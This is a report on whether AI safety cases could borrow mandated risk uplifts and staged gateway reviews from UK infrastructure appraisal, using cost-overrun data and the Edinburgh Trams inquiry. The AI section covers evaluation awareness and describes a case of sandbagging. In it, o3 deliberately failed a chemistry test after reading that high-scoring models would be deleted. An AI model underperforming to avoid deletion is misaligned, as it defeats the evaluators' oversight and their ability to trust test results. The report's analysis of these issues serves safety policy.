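# Mandatory adjustment factors and staged independent review for frontier AI safety cases

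## What safety cases, adjustment factors and gateway reviews are

Before a company releases a frontier AI system, a general-purpose model that roughly matches or exceeds the most capable in existence, somebody has to judge how likely the system is to cause serious harm. The company usually makes the first estimate because it built the system and ran most of the tests, but it also wants to release the system. A regulator can accept the estimate, raise it by a factor set in a rule, or have independent reviewers test the reasoning behind it at each stage of the system's development. A rule could also require both the factor and the reviews.

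For over twenty years, governments have imposed two requirements on large public projects. They raise the project team's own cost estimate (the base estimate) by a required amount (the adjustment factor), and they have outsiders review the project before it moves to its next stage. No government has enacted this combination for AI. Developers write safety cases, and outsiders have reviewed a few of them, but any account of how the two requirements would work together for AI describes a proposed design.

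### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt the older approach, in which a manufacturer only had to show that it had followed a list of design rules. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the resulting system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a starting assumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

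*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example about cyberattacks. The example's top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed. The second is that it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. The evidence for these sub-claims could include results of hacking tests and reports from outside experts who tried to misuse the model. Specialists call this an inability argument because it rests on what the system cannot do.

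A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in the case. For example, if testers ran the model without the software tools that a real attacker would give it, a poor score no longer supports the claim about conventional attacks. The developer then has to retest, narrow the claim or add safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats an unanswered defeater, which does not invalidate the whole case, as a sign of where more evidence or argument is needed. However, its table of defeaters notes that more evidence cannot settle one of them, the doubt that long use of an AI agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways.

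The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker uses it, usually to decide whether to deploy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for either the developer or a regulator to make that decision. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case written for the deployment decision comes too late. In older industries the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas AI safety cases mostly appear once the model is finished. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. Their objection matters for staged review because reviewers who start before training need a safety case to exist by then.

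An adjustment factor can also only be applied to a number, so "unacceptable risk" has to be defined numerically. Buhl and colleagues offer an illustrative limit: the system fails if its annual chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. A developer would then estimate the actual chance and show that it falls below the limit.

That estimate is easy to confuse with confidence in the argument behind it. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose sunny forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty. The forecaster's method is 95% reliable whatever the forecast is. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI developer puts the yearly risk at one in a hundred million, but there is a one-in-five chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is one in a hundred thousand. The overall risk is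 then about one in 500,000, or 200 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

High confidence in a safety case is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone can reach such levels where the components involve judgements about the future. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners think they do.

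### Honest error and deliberate error

An estimate can be too low because the people who made it were too optimistic, or because they wanted approval and deliberately chose a low figure.

The UK government's manual for appraising public spending, the *Green Book* (2026), defines optimism bias as a demonstrated, systematic tendency to be over-optimistic about things like costs, benefits and timetables. The bias occurs even when nobody gains from it. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) describe an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% of them overran.

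Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately making an estimate too optimistic. Construction of the Sydney Opera House began in 1959, before the drawings or funding were complete. Politicians had picked its budget of 7 million Australian dollars to get the project approved before an election. The state premier told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project. The building opened ten years late and cost 102 million dollars.

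The right remedy depends on whether the forecaster is honest. An honest forecaster will usually revise the forecast after seeing how similar projects turned out. More information won't help if the forecaster already knows that the figure is too low, so the remedy has to change the incentives. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) recommends review by independent bodies, a halt to projects with inflated benefits, and professional or even criminal penalties for people who keep producing misleading forecasts.

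A compulsory factor mostly fails to solve the problem of dishonest estimates, because a promoter can lower the base estimate to offset it. If a rule adds 32% to every cost estimate, a promoter who first cuts the estimate by 24% ends up with the original figure. An AI developer facing a tenfold factor on risk could do the same by choosing the more favourable assumption at several points in a long argument, and nobody could detect this from the final number alone. Somebody has to check the base estimate, which is the best reason for pairing the factor with outside review.

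Researchers disagree about how much of the error comes from bias. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 studies in *Reference class forecasting* and found mixed evidence for optimism bias. Most of the studies described it as plausible, some found none, and some found pessimism. Critics of the bias explanation attribute cost overruns to complexity and uncertainty. Flyvbjerg replies that uncertainty alone would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and that errors should have shrunk as data and models improved. Neither happened in 70 years of transport cost data. A regulator can set an adjustment factor without knowing the cause, as long as estimates keep erring mostly in the same direction. The cause matters more for deciding how much independent review to add.

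### Reference class forecasting

The usual way to derive an adjustment factor is reference class forecasting, which corrects an estimate with the recorded forecast errors of similar completed projects. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman illustrated it with a team he joined to write a school curriculum. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. When then asked about comparable teams, one member, an expert in curriculum design, admitted that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team continued anyway and finished after eight years.

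The expert had both forecasts in his head. Reference class forecasting makes people use the second one, in four steps:

1. Choose a class of similar completed projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Plot their forecast errors, meaning the gap between each estimate and the outturn (what the project actually cost or how long it took).
3. Pick a percentile and read off the error there. At P80, 80% of the projects had an error of that size or smaller.
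4. Apply that error to the new base estimate.

The adjusted estimate is *B* × (1 + *u*), where *B* is the base estimate and *u* is the error at the chosen percentile. In Flyvbjerg's class of 172 completed roads, four in five overran by 32% or less, so a road with a base estimate of £100 million would be budgeted at £132 million at P80. An adjustment factor written as an added percentage, such as this 32%, is called an uplift. Choosing the percentile is a policy decision about how often the payer can tolerate an overrun.

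Choosing the class also takes judgement. One study in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues found that matching projects on more characteristics makes forecasts more accurate but shrinks the class, eventually leaving too few cases to rely on. Planners may also be tempted to adjust the forecast because they think their project is better run than the others. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that such adjustments can reintroduce the original bias, and accepts them only on strong evidence.

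Raising estimates can also block good projects. Another study in the review applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The higher estimates would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, without improving overall economic performance. A factor on AI risk could similarly hold back systems that were safe enough.

### Gateway reviews

A gateway review is a short independent review held before a project may pass to its next stage. *About Gateway reviews*, from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, describes the process. A central government unit picks the team, which spends a week reading documents and interviewing everyone from project staff to ministers. The reviewers talk to the project's sponsor at the end of each day. Their final report rates how likely the project is to deliver what it promised, on a five-step scale from green to red. The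 reviews come at set points, such as the first business case, the signing of contracts and the start of service.

Gateway reviews in New Zealand do not pass or fail a project, although the name suggests a barrier and many of the officials whom the auditors met had misunderstood the process. The sponsor decides what to do with the recommendations and need not show the report to anyone, though senior officials do hear about the worst ratings. In Britain, *Gate 3 Review*, guidance from the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), describes the process as a snapshot that does not replace a full audit. A regulator that wanted reviewers to be able to hold up an AI release would have to add that power.

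### What changes when the subject is AI

Reviewers of an AI safety case look largely at test results, whereas reviewers of a road budget look at quantities and prices. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability, for instance by training it further on the task or connecting it to tools. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ties that effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which differences in elicitation changed results on certain tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

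The result may also depend on evaluation awareness, which is the model's ability to recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. The experiment did not test whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

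Models sometimes sandbag, which means they deliberately underperform on a test. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set. If sandbagging is possible, a low score shows only the least that a model can do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this as a defeater against a real safety case. Infrastructure has no exact equivalent, because promoters may shade their figures but a road can't deliberately underperform on a test.

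The bigger difference is that an infrastructure uplift corrects an estimate of a cost or date that is later observed. The error is then added to the reference class, so the next uplift rests on slightly better data. A factor for AI would correct the estimated probability of a harm that may never be observed, even if the estimate was badly wrong. If the true risk were one in a thousand per system per year, ten thousand times the limit of one in ten million, ten systems would still have about a 90% chance of running for ten years without a catastrophe.

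So there is almost no data for the second step of the method, plotting past errors. Even for ordinary projects, Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes, and the UK government cautions that high percentiles such as P90 often fail to capture rare, extreme losses. Those losses are the main concern for AI. A regulator could still set an adjustment factor, but would have to base it on something other than past catastrophes, such as how wrong developers' earlier predictions of their models' abilities were.

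## The UK's percentage uplifts on project costs and timetables

When the British government first set percentages for departments to add to their cost estimates, it had finished projects to learn from, though surprisingly few had usable records. Until then, officials had allowed for risk partly through the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they marked down future costs and benefits. The 6% rate included a hidden allowance for things going wrong, which was the same for every project however risky it was. A high rate also marks down distant costs more heavily, so projects that put off their spending looked better than they should have. The Treasury decided to take the allowance out of the rate and add an explicit percentage to each estimate instead. It hired Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, to work out the percentages.

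### Mott MacDonald's fifty projects

Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) started from 80 projects of the previous twenty years, each worth more than £40 million. The Treasury had supplied 60 of them and the firm added the rest. Thirty dropped out for lack of information. For each of the remaining 50, the researchers compared the outturn with the estimate in the business case, the document a department writes to get a project approved. After taking out the effect of changing construction prices, they calculated

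overrun (%) = 100 × (actual − estimated) / estimated

and asked people who knew the project to divide the overrun among a list of possible causes.

On conventional projects, where the government pays for the works and keeps most of the risk, costs overran by 47% on average and construction took 17% longer than planned. The researchers first sorted the projects by sector, but regrouped them by type of work because prisons and hospitals had similar overruns. Costs overran by 24% on ordinary buildings, 66% on innovative or difficult civil engineering, and 214% on equipment and software. The most common explanation was a poor business case, meaning that departments had won approval before working out what they needed.

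The averages are less reliable than they look. One project strongly influenced the 214% figure, and another, which ran into a major environmental problem, strongly influenced the figure for ordinary civil engineering. The researchers couldn't always tell whether an estimate already included a contingency. Mott MacDonald also saw evidence on several occasions that officials had tailored a cost estimate to the figure they needed for approval. The averages therefore combine honest error and strategic misrepresentation in unknown proportions. An uplift based on them corrects for both only if officials keep understating their figures by about as much as before.

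### The Treasury's table, and how to argue it down

HM Treasury's guidance *Optimism Bias* turned these results into a rule. It lists an upper and a lower percentage for each type of project, and departments were to use these percentages unless they had better evidence of their own.

| Project type | Average cost overrun in the 2002 review | Cost uplift, upper | Cost uplift, lower | Construction time uplift, upper | Construction time uplift, lower |
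|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 24% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 51% | 4% | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 44% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 66% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development | 214% | 200% | 10% | 54% | 10% |
| Outsourcing (running costs) | 41% | 41% | 0% | none | none |

A project counts as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique or very complex. Most new roads are standard civil engineering projects, while an innovative railway is non-standard.

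The word "upper" is misleading, because the upper percentage is roughly the average past overrun (see the second and third columns), so plenty of projects will exceed it. The lower percentage is the overrun to aim for by the time a department signs contracts, if it has managed its risks well. Mott MacDonald set the lower figures by allowing for improvements in practice, some of them less than five years old. Few large projects could have run from start to finish under the newest methods, so the lower figures depend more on judgement than the upper ones.

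A project team starts with the upper percentage and reduces it as it deals with the usual causes of overruns. In the guidance's example, a specialist hospital has a base estimate of £100 million and an upper uplift of 51%, which brings the budget to £151 million. The guidance divides the uplift among causes, including an inadequate business case (23% of the uplift), poor information about the project (6%) and weak contractors (5%). For each cause, the team claims a mitigation factor between 0 (nothing done) and 1 (fully dealt with). In the example, the team has fully dealt with four causes, which removes 15% of the uplift, and has fixed 40% of the business-case problem, which removes another 9%. The uplift therefore falls by 24%, from 51% to 39%, and the budget becomes £139 million, plus about £0.9 million for managing the risks.

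If the team had claimed 80% instead of 40%, the uplift would have dropped to 34% and the budget would have fallen by another £5 million. The team also has an incentive to claim more because HM Treasury tells departments to withhold approval, or attach conditions to it, when the remaining uplift is high. As a safeguard, somebody independent should verify the evidence before the team takes any reduction, for example in a gateway review. Without that check, a team could shrink the uplift while leaving its base estimate unchanged.

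Mott MacDonald's guidance excludes projects with a large element of research. Departments should not apply the percentages directly to them, because a project that has to invent its own technology may never deliver anything. Training a frontier AI model would fall under this exclusion.

### The quarrel over private finance

The 2002 review also covered some projects under the private finance initiative (PFI), in which a company raises the money, builds a hospital or road, and then charges the government for decades to use it. These projects had a cost overrun of 1%, compared with 47% for conventional ones. The Treasury cited this difference as evidence that PFI kept projects on time and on budget.

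In October 2005 a report for the public sector union Unison, *The Private Finance Initiative: a policy built on sand*, attacked that claim. According to Public Finance's *PFI projects are not better value for money, report finds* (2005), the Treasury was insisting that departments add 2% to 24%, the table's range for standard buildings, to cost estimates for construction projects outside PFI. Mott MacDonald had recommended the same percentages for both public and private options. Adding an uplift only to the public option makes the private one look cheaper.

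Pollock, Price and Player (2007) made the academic version of the critique in *An Examination of the UK Treasury's Evidence Base*. They reviewed the five studies the Treasury cited and found that only Mott MacDonald's claimed to compare PFI with conventional procurement. They judged its result uninterpretable because of selection bias, flawed analysis and a sample that included only 11 of 451 PFI projects.

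The review's account of its method supports them. Mott MacDonald measured conventional projects from an early business case and PFI projects from the final one, when planners know far more. The 1% also measured a different quantity, covering only the unexpected payments that the government had to make during construction, as a share of the contract price. It therefore left out overruns that the company absorbed. The firm had already conceded part of this, writing that lower figures for PFI were unsurprising given the later starting point. The comparison was also not the study's original purpose. A Treasury minister's written answer in Hansard (2001) describes the study as confined to conventional procurement.

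The critique weakens the case for PFI more than the case for the uplifts, which came from the other 39 projects. But those 39 projects were spread across six types, an average of six or seven each, which is very little evidence to base a national rule on.

### Larger reference classes for transport

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) soon gave the Department for Transport better uplifts, based on reference class forecasting from 172 roads, 46 railways, and 34 bridges and tunnels. Most of the roads were British, but only three of the railways were. Officials could now choose a percentile, whereas the Treasury's table offered only an average to be argued down. The department kept using Mott MacDonald's figures for buildings and computer systems.

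Those classes covered only estimates made at the full business case, the last of three stages, when the government decides to build. The first two are the strategic outline business case, written while the plan is still rough, and the outline business case. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, added figures for those two stages and enlarged the classes to 355 railways, 977 roads, and 117 bridges and tunnels.

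The extra data changed the answers. The P80 overrun for roads rose from 32% to 47%, though for British roads alone it is 37%.

The update also covers timetables and benefits. Railways took 28% longer than planned on average, measured from the full business case, and the P80 figure was 61%. They carried 25% fewer passengers than forecast. Delays and low ridership can make a railway a much worse investment than its cost overrun alone suggests.

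### A £1 billion railway

Suppose a railway has a base estimate of £1 billion at every stage. That is artificial, since real estimates change as plans develop, but it isolates the effect of the uplift. The Department for Transport's international figures give these budgets:

| Stage | Median overrun | Budget | Mean overrun | Budget | P80 overrun | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline | 19% | £1.19bn | 56% | £1.56bn | 121% | £2.21bn |
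| Outline | 19% | £1.19bn | 33% | £1.33bn | 77% | £1.77bn |
| Full | 19% | £1.19bn | 30% | £1.30bn | 60% | £1.60bn |

The trimmed mean excludes the best and worst 5% of projects. It is still well above the median because a railway can easily go 121% over budget but can't come in that far under.

The three columns suit different budgeting decisions. A minister who wants only a one-in-five chance of having to find more money should set aside £2.21 billion at the first stage. Budgeting at the median leaves an even chance of needing more, and the median is a poor guide for anyone paying for many projects. If a government funded ten such railways at the first stage and budgeted each at the median, it would set aside £11.9 billion. At the mean overrun they would cost £15.6 billion, so the savings on projects that came in under budget would not cover the overspending on the others.

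The consultants suggested using the mean to weigh a project's costs against its benefits. They suggested the median, P65 and P80 as low, middle and high figures for contingency. The percentages apply to a base estimate with no allowance for risk, so adding them to an estimate that already includes a contingency counts the same risk twice.

### Why planning shrinks the tail and leaves the middle alone

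The P80 overrun for railways halves between the first stage and the last, while the median stays the same despite years of preparation. The consultants had expected planning to improve estimates across the board, but they found that it mostly reduces the largest overruns.

They proposed three reasons. Many of the risks lie in construction, and a team can't tell whether its assumptions about the ground or the contractors were right until building starts. Planners also anchor on the first number and adjust it only slightly, so an early underestimate persists through each new version of the business case. Finally, big overruns often come from big changes in what the project is meant to deliver. Most projects never go through such a change, so the risk of one affects the tail of the distribution but barely changes the median.

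In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021), an independent review of the update for the department, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues thought the first two reasons were plausible. They suggested that an extreme problem is hard to ignore even when planners are anchored, so it is found early, while smaller problems stay hidden until construction.

There is reason to be careful with this finding, though. At the full, outline and strategic outline stages, the P80 overruns are 47%, 64% and 108% for roads, 62%, 79% and 123% for bridges and tunnels, and 84%, 101% and 145% for buildings. For each type, the outline figure is 17 points above the full one and the strategic outline figure is 61 points above it. Railways and rolling stock fit the same pattern. Separate measurements of such different projects would be unlikely to match this closely, so the consultants seem to have worked out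 one adjustment for each stage and added it to every type. De Reyck and colleagues noticed something similar in the accompanying spreadsheet, where several values for different stages matched to 13 decimal places. If so, the constant 19% is a general result about how estimates change during planning, and the railways are not independent evidence for it.

Even so, the figures cast doubt on the Treasury's procedure, which assumes that good preparation can cut the uplift for a non-standard civil engineering project from 66% to 6% before contracts are signed. Half of the railways in the 2020 class overran by more than 19%, measured from the full business case. A team that argued its uplift down to 6% would be assuming that it had prepared much better than most of them. Some teams have, but a team is badly placed to judge whether it is one of them.

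### Eighteen British railways

Only 18 of the 355 railways were British. The Department for Transport's consultants considered fewer than 20 projects too few for proper reference class forecasting, and advised using international data wherever the British sample was too small. The British railways had higher mean overruns than the whole class, at 65%, 42% and 39% for the three stages, but a lower median of 12%. A statistical test found no significant difference between British and foreign railways, but with 18 British projects it would detect only a large one.

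The choice between British and international figures matters more for bridges and tunnels. Six British projects overran by 60% on average, measured from the full business case, compared with 28% in the international class. Under the 20-project rule, a new British bridge gets the 28% figure. The rule is defensible because six projects could easily be a run of bad luck, but it discards the only local evidence. For roads, the consultants recommended British figures because there were 202 British cases and signs of a real difference from the international class.

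Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, did have records of 5,294 other rail projects. Their median cost was £650,000, and most were maintenance or upgrades. The consultants left them out of the class for new railways because small repairs are a poor guide to the cost of a new line.

Even a class of 20 projects may not give a reliable P80, because only four projects lie above it and one unusual project can change it a lot. De Reyck and colleagues wanted better support for the claim that 20 to 30 projects are enough, and asked for a comparison of forecasts made since 2004 with the projects' actual costs.

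They judged the update favourably overall, calling its analysis rigorous and its recommendations plausible. But they could not reproduce the results because the data were confidential. They wanted the consultants to hold back part of the data and test the uplifts on it. They also questioned trimming the mean, since the worst projects are part of the risk an uplift is supposed to cover. They would use the mean for contingency too, so that a large set of projects stays within its total budget.

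The constant median did not match the reviewers' own evidence. Three of the four had written a 2015 study of the Network Rail projects. When the reviewers went back to those data, they found median overruns of 40% and 60% at the first two planning stages, and about zero at the next three. The early and late figures are not directly comparable, because the study measured early overruns from the base estimate and later ones from an estimate that included the project team's allowance for risk. The reviewers still expected a real drop between the strategic outline and outline stages, and asked for further investigation.

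The same difference in starting points explains the low late-stage uplifts in the department's own rules. In early 2021 its recommended rail uplifts were 66%, 18% and 4% for the three stages. The first is close to the new mean of 56%, but the last is far below 30%. At the later stages, the department applied its uplift to the average result of a quantified risk assessment, in which the team lists its own risks and simulates their combined cost. For the £1 billion railway, if the team's simulation averages £1.25 billion, a 4% uplift makes £1.30 billion, the same as 30% on the base estimate. If the team is more hopeful and its simulation averages £1.1 billion, the 4% uplift brings the budget to only £1.14 billion. A small uplift on a risk-adjusted figure therefore leaves most of the correction to the team whose optimism it was meant to correct. Any rule that requires a factor has to define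 the number it multiplies as strictly as the factor itself.

### The rule in 2026

The UK government's Green Book, updated in February 2026, still requires departments to make an explicit adjustment at the start of an appraisal, raising their estimates of costs and timetables and lowering their estimates of benefits. A public body should now base the percentages on its own average forecast error on past projects, or on similar projects elsewhere. If it has no such evidence, it can use generic values from the Treasury's supplementary guidance.

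This makes sense only if departments track how their projects turn out. In 2002 Mott MacDonald found disorganised archives and few reviews after completion, and recommended audits when a project finishes and again one and five years later. A department that never did these audits would still be relying on the generic values.

A team can still reduce its adjustment in proportion to the risks it prevents, but it must include the cost of preventing them in the project's core budget. The rest of the adjustment goes into contingency, and the UK government tells departments that they typically should not give that money to the project. The approving body uses the figure to plan its reserves. The uplift can therefore influence whether a project goes ahead, even though it doesn't give the project's managers more money to spend.

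### Did the uplifts make estimates more accurate?

An uplifted estimate could be too high or too low, so the test is whether it is closer to the actual cost or duration than the original estimate was. Some studies elsewhere have tested this. The Department for Transport's consultants describe a study of 420 buildings in Turkey, in which researchers calculated uplifts from three quarters of the projects and tested them on the rest. The uplifts improved the forecasts, especially early in a project, but simple regression did better once the design was complete. In another study, which covered 56 construction projects, reference class forecasting did better than two standard methods and worked best when the reference class came from the same company. This supports the Green Book's preference for using an organisation's own record.

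Other studies on the consultants' list provide weaker evidence. Two of them, on small samples of British offshore wind farms, concluded that a project was more likely to meet its budget if the budget was 15% higher, or 35% to 40% higher. Any project is more likely to meet a higher budget, so these findings don't show that the increases were the right size.

None of these studies tested the British uplifts. A decade after the Treasury's guidance, the National Audit Office's *Over optimism in government projects* (2013) still described over-optimism as "a particularly persistent risk management problem". This is weak evidence against the uplifts, because base estimates can stay optimistic while the adjusted ones improve. The 2020 figures can't show whether the uplifts work, because they compare outturns only with base estimates. The check that De Reyck and colleagues wanted would be stronger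 evidence, since about four in five projects with a P80 budget should finish within it if the uplifts are right.

The same comparison could show whether planners lowered their base estimates to make room for the uplift. If they did, overruns against the base should have grown after the rules came in. The P80 for roads rose from 32% in the 2004 class to 47% in the 2020 one, but the newer class includes many more foreign roads. The British figure of 37% is closer to the old one, and because a quarter of the old class was foreign, the mix of projects alone could explain a difference of that size. Better risk management over the same years would have reduced overruns and could have hidden some lowering of base estimates. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare similar British projects from before and after the rules and check how their planners arrived at the base figure.

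## Edinburgh Trams: what an uplift did and did not do

Two months after the Department for Transport published its rail uplifts in August 2004, the engineering firm Ove Arup applied them to Line 2 of Edinburgh's planned tram network. A committee of the Scottish Parliament had asked Arup to check the business case of tie Limited, the company Edinburgh's council had set up to build the network. According to Flyvbjerg, tie had a base estimate of £255 million and had added 25% for contingency and optimism bias, making about £320 million. Arup instead applied the new rail uplifts to the base estimate, which gave £357 million at P50 (an uplift of 40%) and £400 million at P80 (57%).

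Arup thought even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the point of a decision to build and Line 2 had not yet reached its outline business case. Arup also called the company's grounds for a smaller uplift weak. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the forecast led to a re-evaluation of the tram. But it did not change how the company set its allowance, and the next business case, in May 2005, left out the rail uplifts.

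### How the allowance shrank

The council later rearranged its plans into phases. Phase 1a would run from the airport through the city centre to Newhaven, and phase 1b would add a branch to Granton. A public inquiry chaired by Lord Hardie, which reported in 2023, commissioned an expert report on how the company had handled risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, followed the estimate for phase 1a from one stage to the next:

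| Date | Stage | Total estimate | Allowance for risk | Optimism bias uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Draft interim outline business case | £484m | 24%, combined with optimism bias | included in the 24% |
| Late 2006 | Draft final business case | £500m | 12%, at P90 | none |
| December 2007 | Final business case | £498m | £49m, at P90 | none |
| May 2008 | Contract signature | £512m | about £31m, at P80 | none |

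Flyvbjerg was not a neutral witness, since he had co-written the 2004 guidance, but these figures come from the project's own documents.

The total had barely changed by the final business case, but the allowance had fallen by about half. If the 24% allowance was a share of the base estimate, the base rose from about £390 million in 2005 to £449 million in 2007, and the shrinking allowance absorbed most of the increase. Some of that is how a contingency should work, because planners who discover a cost move it from the allowance to the base. But they then need evidence that the remaining risks are smaller.

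In 2005 the company started from the Treasury's 44% uplift for standard civil engineering, a class that contained only three projects, all roads. It argued that the 66% uplift for non-standard work did not reflect forty years of British experience with light rail, and said that the Mott MacDonald review team had confirmed the choice. The choice was also convenient because, according to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*, on risk and optimism bias, the available funding could cover a 44% uplift but not 57% or 66%. The company's risk manager told the Inquiry that the non-standard allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

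The company then cut the uplift from 44% to 24%, citing progress "to varying degrees" on 237 risks. Each risk's owner used their own judgement to score how well they had dealt with it, and the company based the cut on the average score. Arup had warned in 2004 that this averaging probably made the uplift too low.

By late 2006 the uplift had gone altogether, partly because of the company's procurement strategy. The company planned to finish the design and move the underground pipes and cables before construction began, so that bidders could offer a firm price. It expected optimism bias to be close to zero once it signed the contract. The Treasury's figures did not support so large a reduction. Mott MacDonald had attributed only 2% of the usual overrun on non-standard work to procurement. Even if the strategy had also removed every problem with complex designs (8%) and site conditions (5%),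 it would have reduced a 66% uplift only to 56%.

The other reason was that the company had set its risk allowance at P90. It claimed that this was stricter than the official method for a final business case, which took the average result of the project's own risk simulation and added 6% of the risk-adjusted cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier tested the claim on the figures for both phases together and found it was wrong. The base estimate was £528.4 million and the average simulated risk was £38.6 million, giving a risk-adjusted cost of £567 million. Adding 6% of that, £34 million, to the average simulated risk gives a total allowance of £72.6 million. The company's P90 allowance was £51.6 million, which is £21 million less.

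The company broke the 2006 official guidance, but following it would not have raised an alarm because it required too small an uplift. An allowance of £72.6 million is about 14% of the base, and adding 14% to phase 1a gives roughly £511 million, well within the £545 million that the council and the Scottish Government had available. Flyvbjerg and Budzier trace the 6% to the Mott MacDonald review's lower percentage for non-standard work. The 2006 guidance had turned that target into the standard late-stage uplift for rail, although the 2004 guidance gave 57% at P80 for the same decision.

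### After the council approved the project

The council approved the final business case in December 2007. By then the design was unfinished and the work on pipes and cables was running late, so the main reason for dropping the uplift no longer held. Nobody restored the uplift, and the company cut its remaining allowance.

In February 2008 negotiations with the contractors and other changes added a net £18.65 million to the expected cost. The company cut the risk allowance in its spreadsheet by the same amount, from £49 million to about £30 million, so the total did not change. The new risk manager objected by email that the company still carried the risks. Around the same time the company moved from P90 to P80, which lowered the allowance by about £3 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry did not accept that anyone had told council officials about this move.

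After the contract was signed in May, his superiors told him to take out another £1.3 million. The simulation could not produce that result, so he typed fixed numbers over the formulas. He told colleagues that he had "pockled" the spreadsheet, a Scots word that implies minor dishonesty, and that he doubted the council would notice. The sum was trivial compared with the eventual overrun, but the episode shows strategic misrepresentation in a project that had a risk register, a risk manager and a standard simulation, and whose early underestimates may have been honest.

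### The forecasts and the outcome

The tram opened on 31 May 2014, about three years late, on a 14 km line that stopped at York Place in the city centre, short of Newhaven. The council reported a cost of £776.7 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* gives a best estimate of £835.7 million, after adding items such as compensation to businesses and the cost of borrowing. The extension to Newhaven, which the council estimated at £207 million in 2019, brings the cost of the whole line to more than £1 billion. The Herald reported that the extension's business case included £50 million for optimism bias.

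Arup's £400 million cannot be set against these figures, because the council did not build Line 2 as Arup had reviewed it. The same percentages can be applied to the £449 million base estimate for phase 1a:

| Budget for phase 1a | Amount |
|---|---|
| Final business case, with the company's allowance | £498m |
| Available funding | £545m |
| Rail uplift at P50 (40%) | £629m |
| Rail uplift at P80 (57%) | £705m |
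| Rail uplift at P90 (68%) | £754m |
| Reported cost of the shorter line | £777m |

The reported cost is the fairer comparison because the uplifts covered only capital spending, but it includes inflation during the delay, which the uplifts left out. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after inflation, which appears to fall between P50 and P80. However, they seem to have measured it from the £498 million budget, which already contained an allowance. Measured from the base estimate, the overrun would be about 69%, close to the P90 figure, even though the completed line was shorter than planned.

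So a P80 budget would probably have been too small, though a single outcome cannot show whether the uplift was wrong. Edinburgh was not a freak result, since 6% of the 63 light railways in the experts' class overran by at least 143%. It is more useful to compare the uplifted estimates with the funding. Even the P50 figure was £84 million more than the council and the Scottish Government had, so anyone applying the rail uplifts would have seen that the full line was more likely than not to run out of money.

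The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry concluded in its findings that a correct figure in 2005 would have led to more care before approval, and perhaps to a shorter line or none. Its chapter on risk says only that a correct figure might have done so. The more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, because Arup had given Parliament's committee a correct warning in 2004 and the bills authorising the tram still became law in 2006.

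### Why the tram cost so much

A low allowance makes the budget too small, so more of the final cost counts as an overrun, but it doesn't make the tram more expensive. The tram overran the £498 million estimate by about £279 million. It would have overrun a P80 budget of £705 million by only about £72 million. The council would still have paid the same bill unless it had changed the plan in response to the higher figure.

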